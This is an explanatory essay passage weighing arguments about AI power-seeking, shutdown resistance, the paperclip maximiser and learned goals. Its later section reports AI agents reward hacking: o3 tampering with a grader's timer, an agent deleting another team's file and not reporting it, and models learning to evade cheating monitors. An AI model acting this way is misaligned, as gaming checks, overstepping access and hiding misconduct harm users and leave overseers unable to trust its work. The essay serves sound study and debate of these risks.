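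Turner and his colleagues defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, if nobody knew yet what its rewards would be. The calculation starts with the best total available from the state. It then subtracts the reward for the state itself, because power is about the future, and averages the result over the possible reward functions. Finally, a scaling factor keeps the figure from growing without limit as the discount rate, written γ, approaches 1:

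Power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total from the state − reward for the state)

Suppose every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and γ is 0.9. A robot that is off stays off, so its total is 10 times the reward for being off. Subtracting that reward once leaves 9 times the reward, and multiplying by the scaling factor of 1/9 gives the reward itself. This is 0.5 on average, so the off state has a power of 0.5. From the hallway, the robot can pick the best of the four permanent states. The highest of four such rewards is 0.8 on average, so the hallway has a power of 0.8.

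The same assumption determines how often the robot should switch itself off. The rewards for the four permanent states are independent and come from the same distribution, so each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Being off is therefore best one time in four, and one of the three rooms is best the rest of the time. If there were 99 rooms, being off would be best one time in a hundred.

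Turner and his colleagues didn't have to assume this distribution, because they used "most" reward functions to mean most ways of rearranging the same rewards. If the rewards for the permanent states are 9, 4, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. The 9 goes to being off in 6 of these and to one of the rooms in the other 18, and whichever state gets it is the best choice. The split is the same for any four different numbers.

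State B offers at least as many options as state A if, after some states are relabeled, everything an agent could do from A matches something it could do from B. The theorem is that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards then give B more power as give A more power. A second theorem adds that moving to B is also at least as likely to be the best action, provided the agent has no other route to the states beyond A and B. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so it usually gives the agent less power than the alternative, and moving to it is usually less likely to be the best action.

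From this, the paper concluded that optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". It only conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Its definition of power is far from the everyday idea. In the hallway example, a robot that destroys its own off-switch loses a little power, falling from 0.8 to 0.75, because switching itself off was one of its options. In the coffee robot's case, somebody else controls the switch, and a model can't show whether the robot would resist that person unless it includes them.

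### Why "one in four" is not a forecast

The one-in-four figure applies to a robot with randomly assigned rewards. Developers, however, choose what to reward, and if they want a robot that shuts down when asked, they can reward it for doing so. They may do this badly, and the robot may learn something else, but how often that happens depends on the training and can't be worked out by counting rooms. The theorem is also about optimal policies, which training doesn't usually produce.

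Thorstad has three objections to using the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. The first is that it addresses the wrong step. Resistance to shutdown matters mainly as a reply to people who say they could just switch off a machine that was trying to take over. It doesn't explain why the machine was trying to take over. An agent with more power, in the paper's sense, is better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could be saving whales or helping people. This objection weakens the claim that the machine will seize power much more than the claim that it will resist being switched off, and the coffee example covers only the second claim.

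His next objection is that, if the theorem did describe a real danger, the danger would be absurdly easy to remove. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. In the hallway example, if the off-switch leads to 97 different permanent dreams instead of a single off state, and there are still three rooms, the best of the 100 permanent states is a dream 97 times out of 100.

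Someone who relies on the theorem can accept that this would work, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or they can reply that an intelligent agent would see that the dreams were all much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable, but it gives up the method of counting states, whose result depends on how the modeler chose to define them. That method was also the reason for thinking that the agent would avoid shutdown.

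Finally, Thorstad argues that what an agent would do with rearranged values is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has. Suppose he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As in the hallway, there are 24 ways to rearrange the four numbers, and in 18 of them he commits a crime. This doesn't give him a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because he got his values from his upbringing and his ability to learn what matters, not at random. He expects an intelligent machine with reasonably good training to be similar.

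That last expectation is the weakest part of his case. People who think training often produces strange goals will say that a machine isn't like a person with a decent upbringing, and the theorem can't settle who is right. The disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which is the subject of Carlsmith's third premise.

### Turner's corrections

Turner had begun to qualify his results before the 2021 paper came out. His 2019 post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* discussed a problem that Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had found in his interpretation of an early version of the theorem. His example was a student with three possible careers. College leads to two of them. Trade school leads to the third, and its graduates can still go to college afterwards, so it gives the student more power by keeping all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the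 best, the student should go straight to college two times out of three. The most powerful position can be too far out of the way to be worth reaching. Turner concluded that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought".

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally. They observed that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal", and argued that what matters is whether changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect an agent to different outcomes. This covers agents that choose the best of a few random plans and agents that settle for a good enough result. So a defender of the short version can fairly say that imperfect agents aren't automatically safe. However, the new result still relies on counting the settings that lead to each outcome, and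 developers don't choose settings at random.

Turner came to think that the 2021 paper also had a more basic fault. On his website, where he writes as TurnTrout, he says the paper mistakenly treats reward as the thing an AI system tries to get, and that it does so "super strongly". In most current training methods, reward determines how strongly each example changes the network, and he compares it to a "per-datapoint learning rate". Training on rewards for fetching coffee might produce a system that wants rewards, one that wants people to have coffee, or one with habits that usually result in coffee. A theorem about which reward functions favour survival doesn't show which of these systems will emerge, and only some of them would have a reason to stop people from using the off-switch.

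By 2024, Turner regretted much of this work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had misdirected "thousands of hours" to proving power-seeking theorems because of the confusion about reward. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them.

The same essay includes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's test of such arguments, which considers a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples. Of the vast number of possible functions that fit all the examples, nearly all give wrong answers for most other sums. Counting functions would therefore suggest that the network will memorise its examples and fail on everything else, but in practice it learned to add. The fact that most possible systems have some property, such as a wish to stay switched on, is a poor guide to what training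 will produce.

This is a partial retraction. Turner added disclaimers to the 2021 paper, though he says he still likes it and thinks it was well written within its scope. The proofs remain correct, but he gave up his view of what they imply about real systems, which is the part a popular account would repeat.

### What other proofs support

Gallow started from assumptions generous to the advocates. He supposed that a superintelligent agent, which he called Sia, would be perfectly rational and would have desires chosen at random from all possible desires. Sia's desires would then be equally likely to favour either option in any single decision between two options, however complicated, including a choice between being off and being in one particular room.

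Gallow did find some biases when Sia has more options or makes several decisions in a row. She is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. She also favors actions that give her more choices later, which is why the hallway robot usually prefers having three rooms to being off. In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Gallow considers this last bias the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It supports part of the coffee argument, since Sia may refuse to let people switch her off if they plan to change what she wants.

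He found no general bias towards survival or towards gathering resources. In one of his examples, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices than stopping does, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. How likely she is to play depends on whether she can commit to a plan in advance. An agent that tends to keep its options open can therefore risk its own life.

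Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they like round numbers, but they are very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to exterminate humanity. He concludes that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

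The philosopher Christian Tarsney reached a more favourable result in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He too began with an agent whose goals are random, and defined power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to bring them about with greater probability. If one position offers everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If that position expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. This gives some support to the coffee argument, because survival is rarely a disadvantage when a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead one can do.

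But in real choices, gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proved that no ranking of positions by power can predict in every case which position random agents will tend to choose. In a version of his proof with four possible outcomes, an agent chooses between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, leaving the others at one in six. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first position, because it is then certain to get a result it likes, compared with a five-in-six chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. Predicting the agent's choice therefore requires knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

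The problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Someone who can bring about any outcome doesn't have to choose between abilities. Tarsney therefore expects the claim to be more predictive for superhuman AI systems that could realistically take control of everything, unless seeking power requires large sacrifices or they can already expect a very good result without it. If future systems live in a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and give up a lot to pursue their ambitions, the claim may predict little about what they will do. Bostrom drew a similar distinction between a superintelligence with no rivals and one with many.

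More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested. In his sense, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way. A short version of the argument that moves from "the AI will gain power" to "humanity will lose it" assumes this kind of conflict. That assumption seems reasonable if the AI's goals leave no room for people, but much less so if they do.

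### The case for the short version

A defender can answer that Russell had a different kind of machine in mind. The coffee robot relentlessly pursues one objective and cares about nothing else. The analogy with Thorstad and the bank fails for such a machine, because his other values stop him from robbing the bank and the robot has no other values. If the robot plans far enough ahead and has a good chance of success, saying that power is useful to it is nearly the same as saying that it will pursue power. In that case, the short version has left out a condition that its author takes for granted.

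Developers also have commercial reasons to build machines that are more like this. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one reader pointed out that Turner's essay dealt with language models after fairly light further training. The reader asked about systems trained by very long reinforcement learning on rich tasks, and rewarded for results, until they learn to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he replied, though he still didn't think it obvious that this would lead to doom by default. Another commenter called the essay "deeply confused", partly because companies had already moved beyond the kind of training it discussed.

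Some defenders also argue that capable systems will become more single-minded as they improve. An agent with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that each look good to it and end up worse off, so training for success should remove the inconsistencies. Tarsney doubts this argument. Bostrom had already noticed a gap in a similar argument about inconsistent beliefs. Removing the inconsistencies takes effort, and an agent that never meets anyone trying to exploit it may lose very little by keeping them.

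Evidence from recent models is mixed. In the tests by Ajayi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 often failed the consistency checks, though less often when it could reason first. It was far less consistent than the perfectly consistent agent in the proofs, although a defender of the argument would predict the improvement with reasoning. But those tests measured choices between written statements. A system could answer such questions inconsistently and still be very persistent in a task that takes days. The coffee argument requires that persistence, and an agent doesn't need consistent preferences about unrelated things to notice that it can't finish its work while it's switched off.

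How much certainty the argument needs also depends on its purpose. Tarsney says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. By that standard, the short version can overstate how certain we can be about what such a machine will do and still justify testing for power-seeking before release. But it cannot support a prediction that the machine will take over unless the author adds that the machine pursues a distant goal above nearly everything else, that it has a good chance of winning, and that its goal leaves little room for people.

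## The paperclip maximiser: two different lessons from one story

The paperclip maximiser is the best-known example of a machine with one overriding goal. In the version most people hear, somebody tells a very intelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI buys wire, builds factories and improves its own software to work faster. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it can use. Eventually it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclips and paperclip factories.

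The story illustrates orthogonality, because the machine is brilliant but has a worthless goal, and instrumental convergence, because it gathers resources and resists shutdown to achieve that goal. But neither idea explains how the machine came to have that goal. In the popular version, somebody asked it for paperclips, and the moral (the "wishing lesson") is to be careful what you ask a powerful machine to do, because it will do exactly that.

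In October 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the story. In his account, the developers were aiming at something other than paperclips, and the AI ended up with a goal that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The training lesson from this version is that developers can't determine a machine's goal just by deciding what to tell it. The wishing lesson is about goal specification, and the training lesson is about goal misgeneralisation and its more extreme relatives. Many researchers call these problems outer and inner misalignment.

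Yudkowsky's account now appears in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. Under the new name, the machine fills the universe with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Nobody would ask for those, so readers are less likely to think that someone did. According to the entry, paperclips had seemed a good illustration because nobody was likely to build a paperclip maximiser and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, paperclips carry little emotional weight. But a business might well ask for paperclips, so the example probably led readers to think that someone had.

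### The record from 2003

Yudkowsky's claim is partly about history, and two texts from 2003 are relevant to it. One is a message he sent on 11 March to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. In it he described a hostile AI as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and added that this seems stupid to us only because of our moral make-up. That is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom published under that name nine years later. The passage doesn't explain where the machine's goal came from, so it supports neither lesson.

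Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips twice. He first gave them as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal, to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Later he explained how such a machine might come about. He wanted developers to give a superintelligence the top goal of philanthropy, and they could fail if "a well-meaning team of programmers" made a big mistake in designing its goal system. Nobody in the paper asks the machine for paperclips, so Yudkowsky is right on this point and the popular version is wrong.

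The popular moral, however, appears in the same paragraph, where Bostrom warned of a superintelligence that creates a world people think they want but that lacks something essential. He concluded that we should be careful what we wish for, because we might get it. His programmers don't fit the training lesson very well either. He expected designers to "specify" the machine's original motivations, and he recommended an explicit structure with a clearly identified top goal. Writing down the wrong goal is a different failure from a training process producing a goal that nobody wrote. The distinction between inner and outer alignment became standard only after 2019.

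There is better evidence that Yudkowsky had the idea behind the training lesson early, though not in connection with paperclips. In 2006 he was arguing with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted to give machines good values by training them with examples and rewards. Hibbard (2006) quotes him as objecting to a problem "general to supervised learning and reinforcement", which changing the algorithm would not remove. Yudkowsky granted that even an ordinary neural network could tell a tiny molecular picture of a smiley face from a smiling human. But he argued that a vast number of rules fit the same training examples, and the developers have only one in mind. Two years later he described an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

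But he and his colleagues also taught the wishing lesson. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) collects examples from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. In an essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, without specifying that she should be alive. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse gets a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. He explained that the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

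Yudkowsky sometimes used the paperclip maximiser for a third purpose, to explain instrumental convergence. Caplan (2016), an economist who doubts the case for AI risk, quotes him doing this.

The wiki's editors also revised their account of the story's origin. The older LessWrong Wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, credited Bostrom with the idea and described a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its collection. Alignment Forum editors later credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. At one stage the entry stated as fact that the story was originally meant to illustrate inner misalignment. An editor then attributed this claim to Yudkowsky by adding the words "Yudkowsky has since stated". The entry still lists only orthogonality and instrumental convergence as the ideas the story illustrates.

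Not every populariser blamed a careless request. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* reprints a press article in which the AI "decides" to amass paperclips for no stated reason. Other writers imagine a paperclip company building the first true AI.

So popularisers often added the customer, but they didn't invent the moral, which they could have found in Bostrom's paper or in MIRI's own talks. Yudkowsky may be remembering his private intention correctly, but neither passage from 2003 confirms it. A story about an unexplained goal was also bound to change meaning for readers as the technology changed. In 2003 it was natural to imagine programmers writing a goal into a machine, but by 2022 the leading companies were training huge neural networks whose goals, if they had any, nobody had written down.

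### Why the lesson matters for the remedy

Someone who accepts the wishing lesson will try to write a better wish. The person outside the burning building can add that their mother should be alive, and then that she should not be badly burned, but there will always be something else they forgot.

Carlsmith sets out an argument that getting the goal nearly right may not help much. Two goals can agree in ordinary situations but lead to very different outcomes when a powerful machine pursues each to its limit. He borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander to the train lines around San Francisco. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. This is why Yudkowsky thinks a slightly wrong goal could lose nearly everything of value. "Paperclips" has become a general word for whatever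 worthless thing such a machine would produce.

Carlsmith thinks this argument may prove too much. People's values differ too, so if any small difference is fatal, most people are paperclip maximisers relative to one another. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with futures like those Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as one in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever or one in which they live inside pleasant simulations. Anyone who would trust a decent stranger with great power more than a paperclip maximiser must think that values close to their own are sometimes good enough.

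There are also ways to avoid having to specify a goal perfectly. Soares recommended starting with goals of limited scope. Bostrom suggested in the 2003 paper that people could ask the superintelligence itself to work out what they meant by a request, so that clumsy wording would matter less.

If the training lesson is right, even a perfectly worded request won't help, because the machine already has a different goal. It may understand the request and carry it out only for as long as doing so serves that goal. Developers would have to change the training, for instance by choosing different examples and rewards. They would also have to test the system in unfamiliar situations, find ways to examine its goals, and hold back its release if they can't tell what those goals are.

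Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects goals to be harder to get right than beliefs because "reality hits back" when a machine has a false belief. If it overestimates the strength of its wire, its paperclips break, and it learns. But if its goal is to make paperclips and its makers wanted happy people, nothing corrects it as long as it behaves well in the situations they test. A machine can therefore keep becoming more competent without its goal getting any closer to the one its makers intended.

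A reader who knows only the popular version could reasonably draw two conclusions that the training lesson doesn't support. One is that the danger will disappear once machines understand ordinary speech. The other is that there never was much danger, since no sensible company would order unlimited paperclips.

### Barnett and the machine that understands

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it could generally infer what people meant, such as that somebody who wants their mother out of a burning building wants her alive. To many readers of the old essays, this looked like a refutation. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger disagreed, because they thought the problem had always been making a machine care about human values, not making it understand them.

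Matthew Barnett, who has written widely about AI risk, thought that this left out half of what MIRI had said. A person can fail to do what you want because your instructions don't capture it, or because they don't want to obey you. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard for AI. Part of the first problem was finding a function that rates how good any outcome is by human standards. A machine that understands human values doesn't necessarily provide this, since it might lie about them or keep quiet. But GPT-4 will answer openly when asked whether an outcome is good, and Barnett judged its answers to be nearly as reliable as an average person's. He concluded that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI's researchers should be somewhat more optimistic.

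He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI had expected advanced AIs not to understand human values. Many readers thought he had made the second claim, so he added a note at the top of the post asking them not to read it that way.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. Getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because it makes setting an AI's preferences more dangerous. Developers who have only an unreliable method for doing this are in more trouble when the preferences they need to set are long and complicated.

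A commenter summarised the remaining disagreement by suggesting that the message might no longer have to be long, because developers can write a few lines of code that ask GPT what is good. Somebody on MIRI's side replied that a few lines of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up, which wouldn't solve the alignment problem, so there was no reason to think asking GPT would. Others thought this was a bad comparison because a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and have access to all its information.

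This exchange depends on timing, which popular versions of the story usually leave out. Bensinger had argued in an earlier essay that programmers must give a young AI its goals before it is intelligent enough to understand what they meant. By the time it understands, it already has its own goals and no reason to replace them with better ones. Language models instead understood a great deal about human values while they were still too weak to resist correction. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues, whom Barnett quotes, admitted that neither of them had predicted such good language abilities so early.

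Whether this helps depends on what developers can do with it. Bensinger asked for concrete examples, and one critic proposed making systems think in written language that humans can read. Bensinger doubted that a few ideas like that would solve a major part of the problem. Yudkowsky counted language models as a small reason for hope, but he thought the success of deep learning in general was a much larger reason for pessimism, because nobody can see clearly what goes on inside such networks.

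It is also unclear what would show that a model understands values but doesn't have them, a question another commenter put to Yudkowsky about GPT-4. Barnett went further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He granted that GPT-4's good behaviour could be fake, but found it more plausible that its training had simply worked and would carry over to new situations. Vojta Kovarik was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences. He saw it as an open question whether much more powerful systems would care robustly, without also caring about other things and without breaking down when they pursue a goal much harder and for much longer.

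Barnett made a good case against the literal form of the wishing lesson. He didn't expect systems in the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, and it would be odd to keep using the story of the brooms to frighten people. His post doesn't address whether a system will act on what it understands, so it doesn't weaken the training lesson, as he more or less said himself.

### Russell's cure for cancer

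Stuart Russell tells a version of the story with a goal that nearly everyone shares. A machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to the whole human population so that it can run more trials. This is the wishing lesson again, because the request left out everything else that people care about. Russell's remedy, as in his coffee example, is a machine that is uncertain about its objective and therefore lets people correct it.

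Thorstad objects that developers are unlikely to build many machines that care so little about anything else, and GPT-4o rejected the plan on moral grounds when he put it to the model. This is a reasonable answer to the wishing lesson, because an ordinary chatbot recognised limits that the request had left unstated. It is a much weaker answer to the training lesson, because a machine that secretly had a different goal could give the same reply.

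A 2017 MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes, has its own cancer example, in which the machine steals resources, covers the natural world with robotic laboratories and kidnaps people to use as test subjects. The agenda describes writing out human intentions in full as implausible, if not impossible, which supports Barnett's reading of the history. But it warns that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal might still not pursue it, just as people who know what natural selection "intended" sex for still use contraceptives. This supports MIRI's claim that it did not invent the distinction between understanding and caring as an excuse after GPT-4. Popular retellings of such examples tend to omit this warning, though they keep the kidnapping.

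### Cheating in current systems

Current AI agents often satisfy the literal wording of a task but ignore its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published measurements of it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the highest rates as 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

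Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of these cases. An agent assigned to free up space in a file store that several teams shared deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The case resembles Mickey's broom, and at first sight such results favour the wishing lesson, since perhaps somebody should have told the agent to leave other people's files alone.

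Experiments with clearer instructions are a better test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 was meant to write a very fast program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated, submitted it, and tampered with the timer so that its program seemed to take almost no time. The researchers asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

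On another task, the researchers added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the task was presented as helping scientists with work that had real consequences. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, but METR knew of only one comparable case of cheating among them.

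METR contrasts this with older examples, such as a program that scored points in a boat-racing game without racing. That program had no concept of a race, so its behaviour could be a failure of understanding. On many tasks, a failure of understanding doesn't explain o3's behaviour. This is a mild form of the gap between understanding and caring that MIRI's side described in the dispute with Barnett.

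The evidence is mixed. On some tasks o3 reliably thought its cheating was what the user wanted, and METR considered that models might treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are allowed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least occasionally. AISI counted actions outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules, and never prompted the models to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when questioned afterwards, the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They may not have understood that it was wrong, or they may have answered dishonestly.

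Instructions sometimes help, too. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, another test of how often agents cheat, told IT Brew that plain guardrails such as "Do your own work" can be effective (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*). *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025) confirms that o3 often cheated even when told not to, but reports that the models were quite sensitive to changes in the prompt.

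On balance, this supports a weaker form of Yudkowsky's training lesson. How an agent responds to a clear instruction depends heavily on what it learned in training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that such cheating often begins in training, when a model is rewarded for passing a check and learns to pass it without doing the work. METR adds that models receive no reward for their scores in evaluations like these, so a model that cheats in one is probably repeating a habit from training. Cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. According to Faisal, Anthropic research published in August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to show more serious kinds of misalignment.

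The wishing lesson still applies earlier, when developers design the model's rewards. If a model learns to cheat because the check was a poor measure of the task, its developers did, in a sense, make a careless wish. METR suggests repairing the faulty check when a model exploits it, which amounts to making a better wish. But the repair changes what the model learns next, not the goals or habits it already has. A user who writes a more careful request has even less influence over those.

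These results also don't show anything like a goal of filling the universe with squiggles. The models cheated to get a passing score, which is very close to what their developers had rewarded. It takes further argument to show that a machine could end up with a goal that looks arbitrary, and then that it would pursue that goal at everybody's expense.

The range in Gray Swan's figures is also a reason for some optimism. Every model faced the same scenarios, and one cheated almost eighty times as often as another, so developers' choices probably make a large difference. Google's models alone ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. The exact numbers are uncertain, partly because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. It cheated 11 percent of the time on CheatBench, where it was the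 most honest model tested.

A low cheating rate may mean that GPT-6.2 Astra has learned to do what people want, or that it has partly learned what its examiners look for. METR warned in 2025 that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Gray Swan's percentages count only the cheating its methods can find, so they can't by themselves distinguish between these explanations.

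## The evolution analogy: "you don't get what you train for"

Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy from biology to argue that training can produce goals much stranger than getting a passing score. Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", begins with two characters, Klurl and Trapaucius, who watch apes on the savannah and try to predict how the apes will develop.

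Natural selection kept the genes that helped their carriers reproduce. Apes who liked sweet food got more calories, and apes who liked sex had more offspring. Their human descendants still like both, but have invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy, and contraception. By analogy, an AI trained to be helpful may not want to be helpful. It may want other things that went along with helpfulness in training, and once it has more options, it may find ways to get them without helping anyone.

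Besides making this comparison, the chapter argues that some of the complications between training and goals will be hard to spot or fix, and that others will appear only after a machine has reflected on what it wants or has built other machines. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saying "if any fool builds it, everyone dies" if all the complications showed up early and had easy solutions.

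The commonly circulated version is shorter. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* describes it as the argument that evolution's "goal" is for animals to replicate their genes, but humans don't much want to, and people develop AI in a similar way, so AI systems will not share the goals people give them. This version relies entirely on the analogy and changes "may not" to "will not" in the conclusion.

### What the technical paper claimed

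Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues worked out the technical version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They used "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score best by a standard stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, though the person who designed it was. Gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts every parameter of a network slightly to reduce its error, is an optimiser. The network it produces might be one too, in which case they called it a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

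Nobody writes the mesa-optimiser's internal objective, and training scores only what the network does. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network whose objective is light and a network whose objective is pressing the button will both press it as often as they can, so they get the same score. If somebody later disconnects the lamp, only the network whose objective is light has a reason to stop pressing.

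Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an example from another field. Natural selection produced brains that make their own plans, and people mostly don't care how common their genes are. In a footnote, the researchers said they did not expect the comparison to "live up to intense scrutiny". They offered it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen, and promised more careful arguments later in the paper.

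Those arguments address two questions, and the popular version skips the first, which is whether a trained network would have goals at all. Training has a limited amount of optimisation to spend, which the paper calls P. It can spend all of it on ready-made habits for each of N kinds of situation, or it can spend part of it, f(x), on building a planner that contributes an amount x in any situation. Each situation then gets

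(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and building a planner that contributes 10 uses up 500 of it. With ten kinds of situation, habits alone provide 100 for each, while the planner and the remaining habits provide 60. With a thousand kinds of situation, habits alone provide only 1 for each, while the planner and the remaining habits provide 10.5. Varied tasks therefore favour planners. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

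A planner may end up wanting useful stand-ins for the real objective, because pursuing them takes less computation than working everything out. For example, a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe. If it cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A network might acquire stand-ins for the same reason, and they would stop working when circumstances changed.

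At one point the paper makes the stronger claim that most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong goal, because many goals fit the same training data. This is a counting argument like those Turner later abandoned. But Hubinger and colleagues also argued that training might favour a wrong goal because some wrong goals will usually be simpler than the right one.

They ended by calling their work "still only speculative". They were confident that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers, but didn't know whether later systems would. They also noted that such systems might hardly ever arise, in which case the problem would disappear. The chapter title is too short to include these caveats.

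### Genomes and parameters

Natural selection and gradient descent both keep whatever works without understanding it, but they differ in almost every other respect. Several critics prefer to compare AI training with selective breeding, which lies somewhere between the two.

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | The mix of genes in a population | Every parameter of one network |
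| What guides each change | Which animals reproduce | Which animals the breeder picks | A separate correction for each parameter |
| Who chooses the conditions | Nobody | The breeder | The developers |
| Who inspects the result | Nobody | The breeder, from the animal's body and behaviour | The developers, with tests and some methods for looking inside |
| What comes out | A genome, which grows a brain that still has to learn | A genome, which grows a brain that still has to learn | The trained network |

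Yudkowsky and Soares know about these differences. *Resources for Chapter 4*, in their online supplement, lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions the chapter covers, at least implicitly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, based on about 3 billion letters at two bits each. Much of that is repetitive. All the information that natural selection accumulated about building a human had to fit into that space, and selection could add only a handful of bits per generation.

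Gradient descent has far more room to store information. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much as the genome. For each batch of text, the training software calculates how a small change to each parameter would have affected the model's predictions, then adjusts all the parameters. The supplement concludes that a network can learn much more from a thousand batches than selection stores in genes over a thousand generations.

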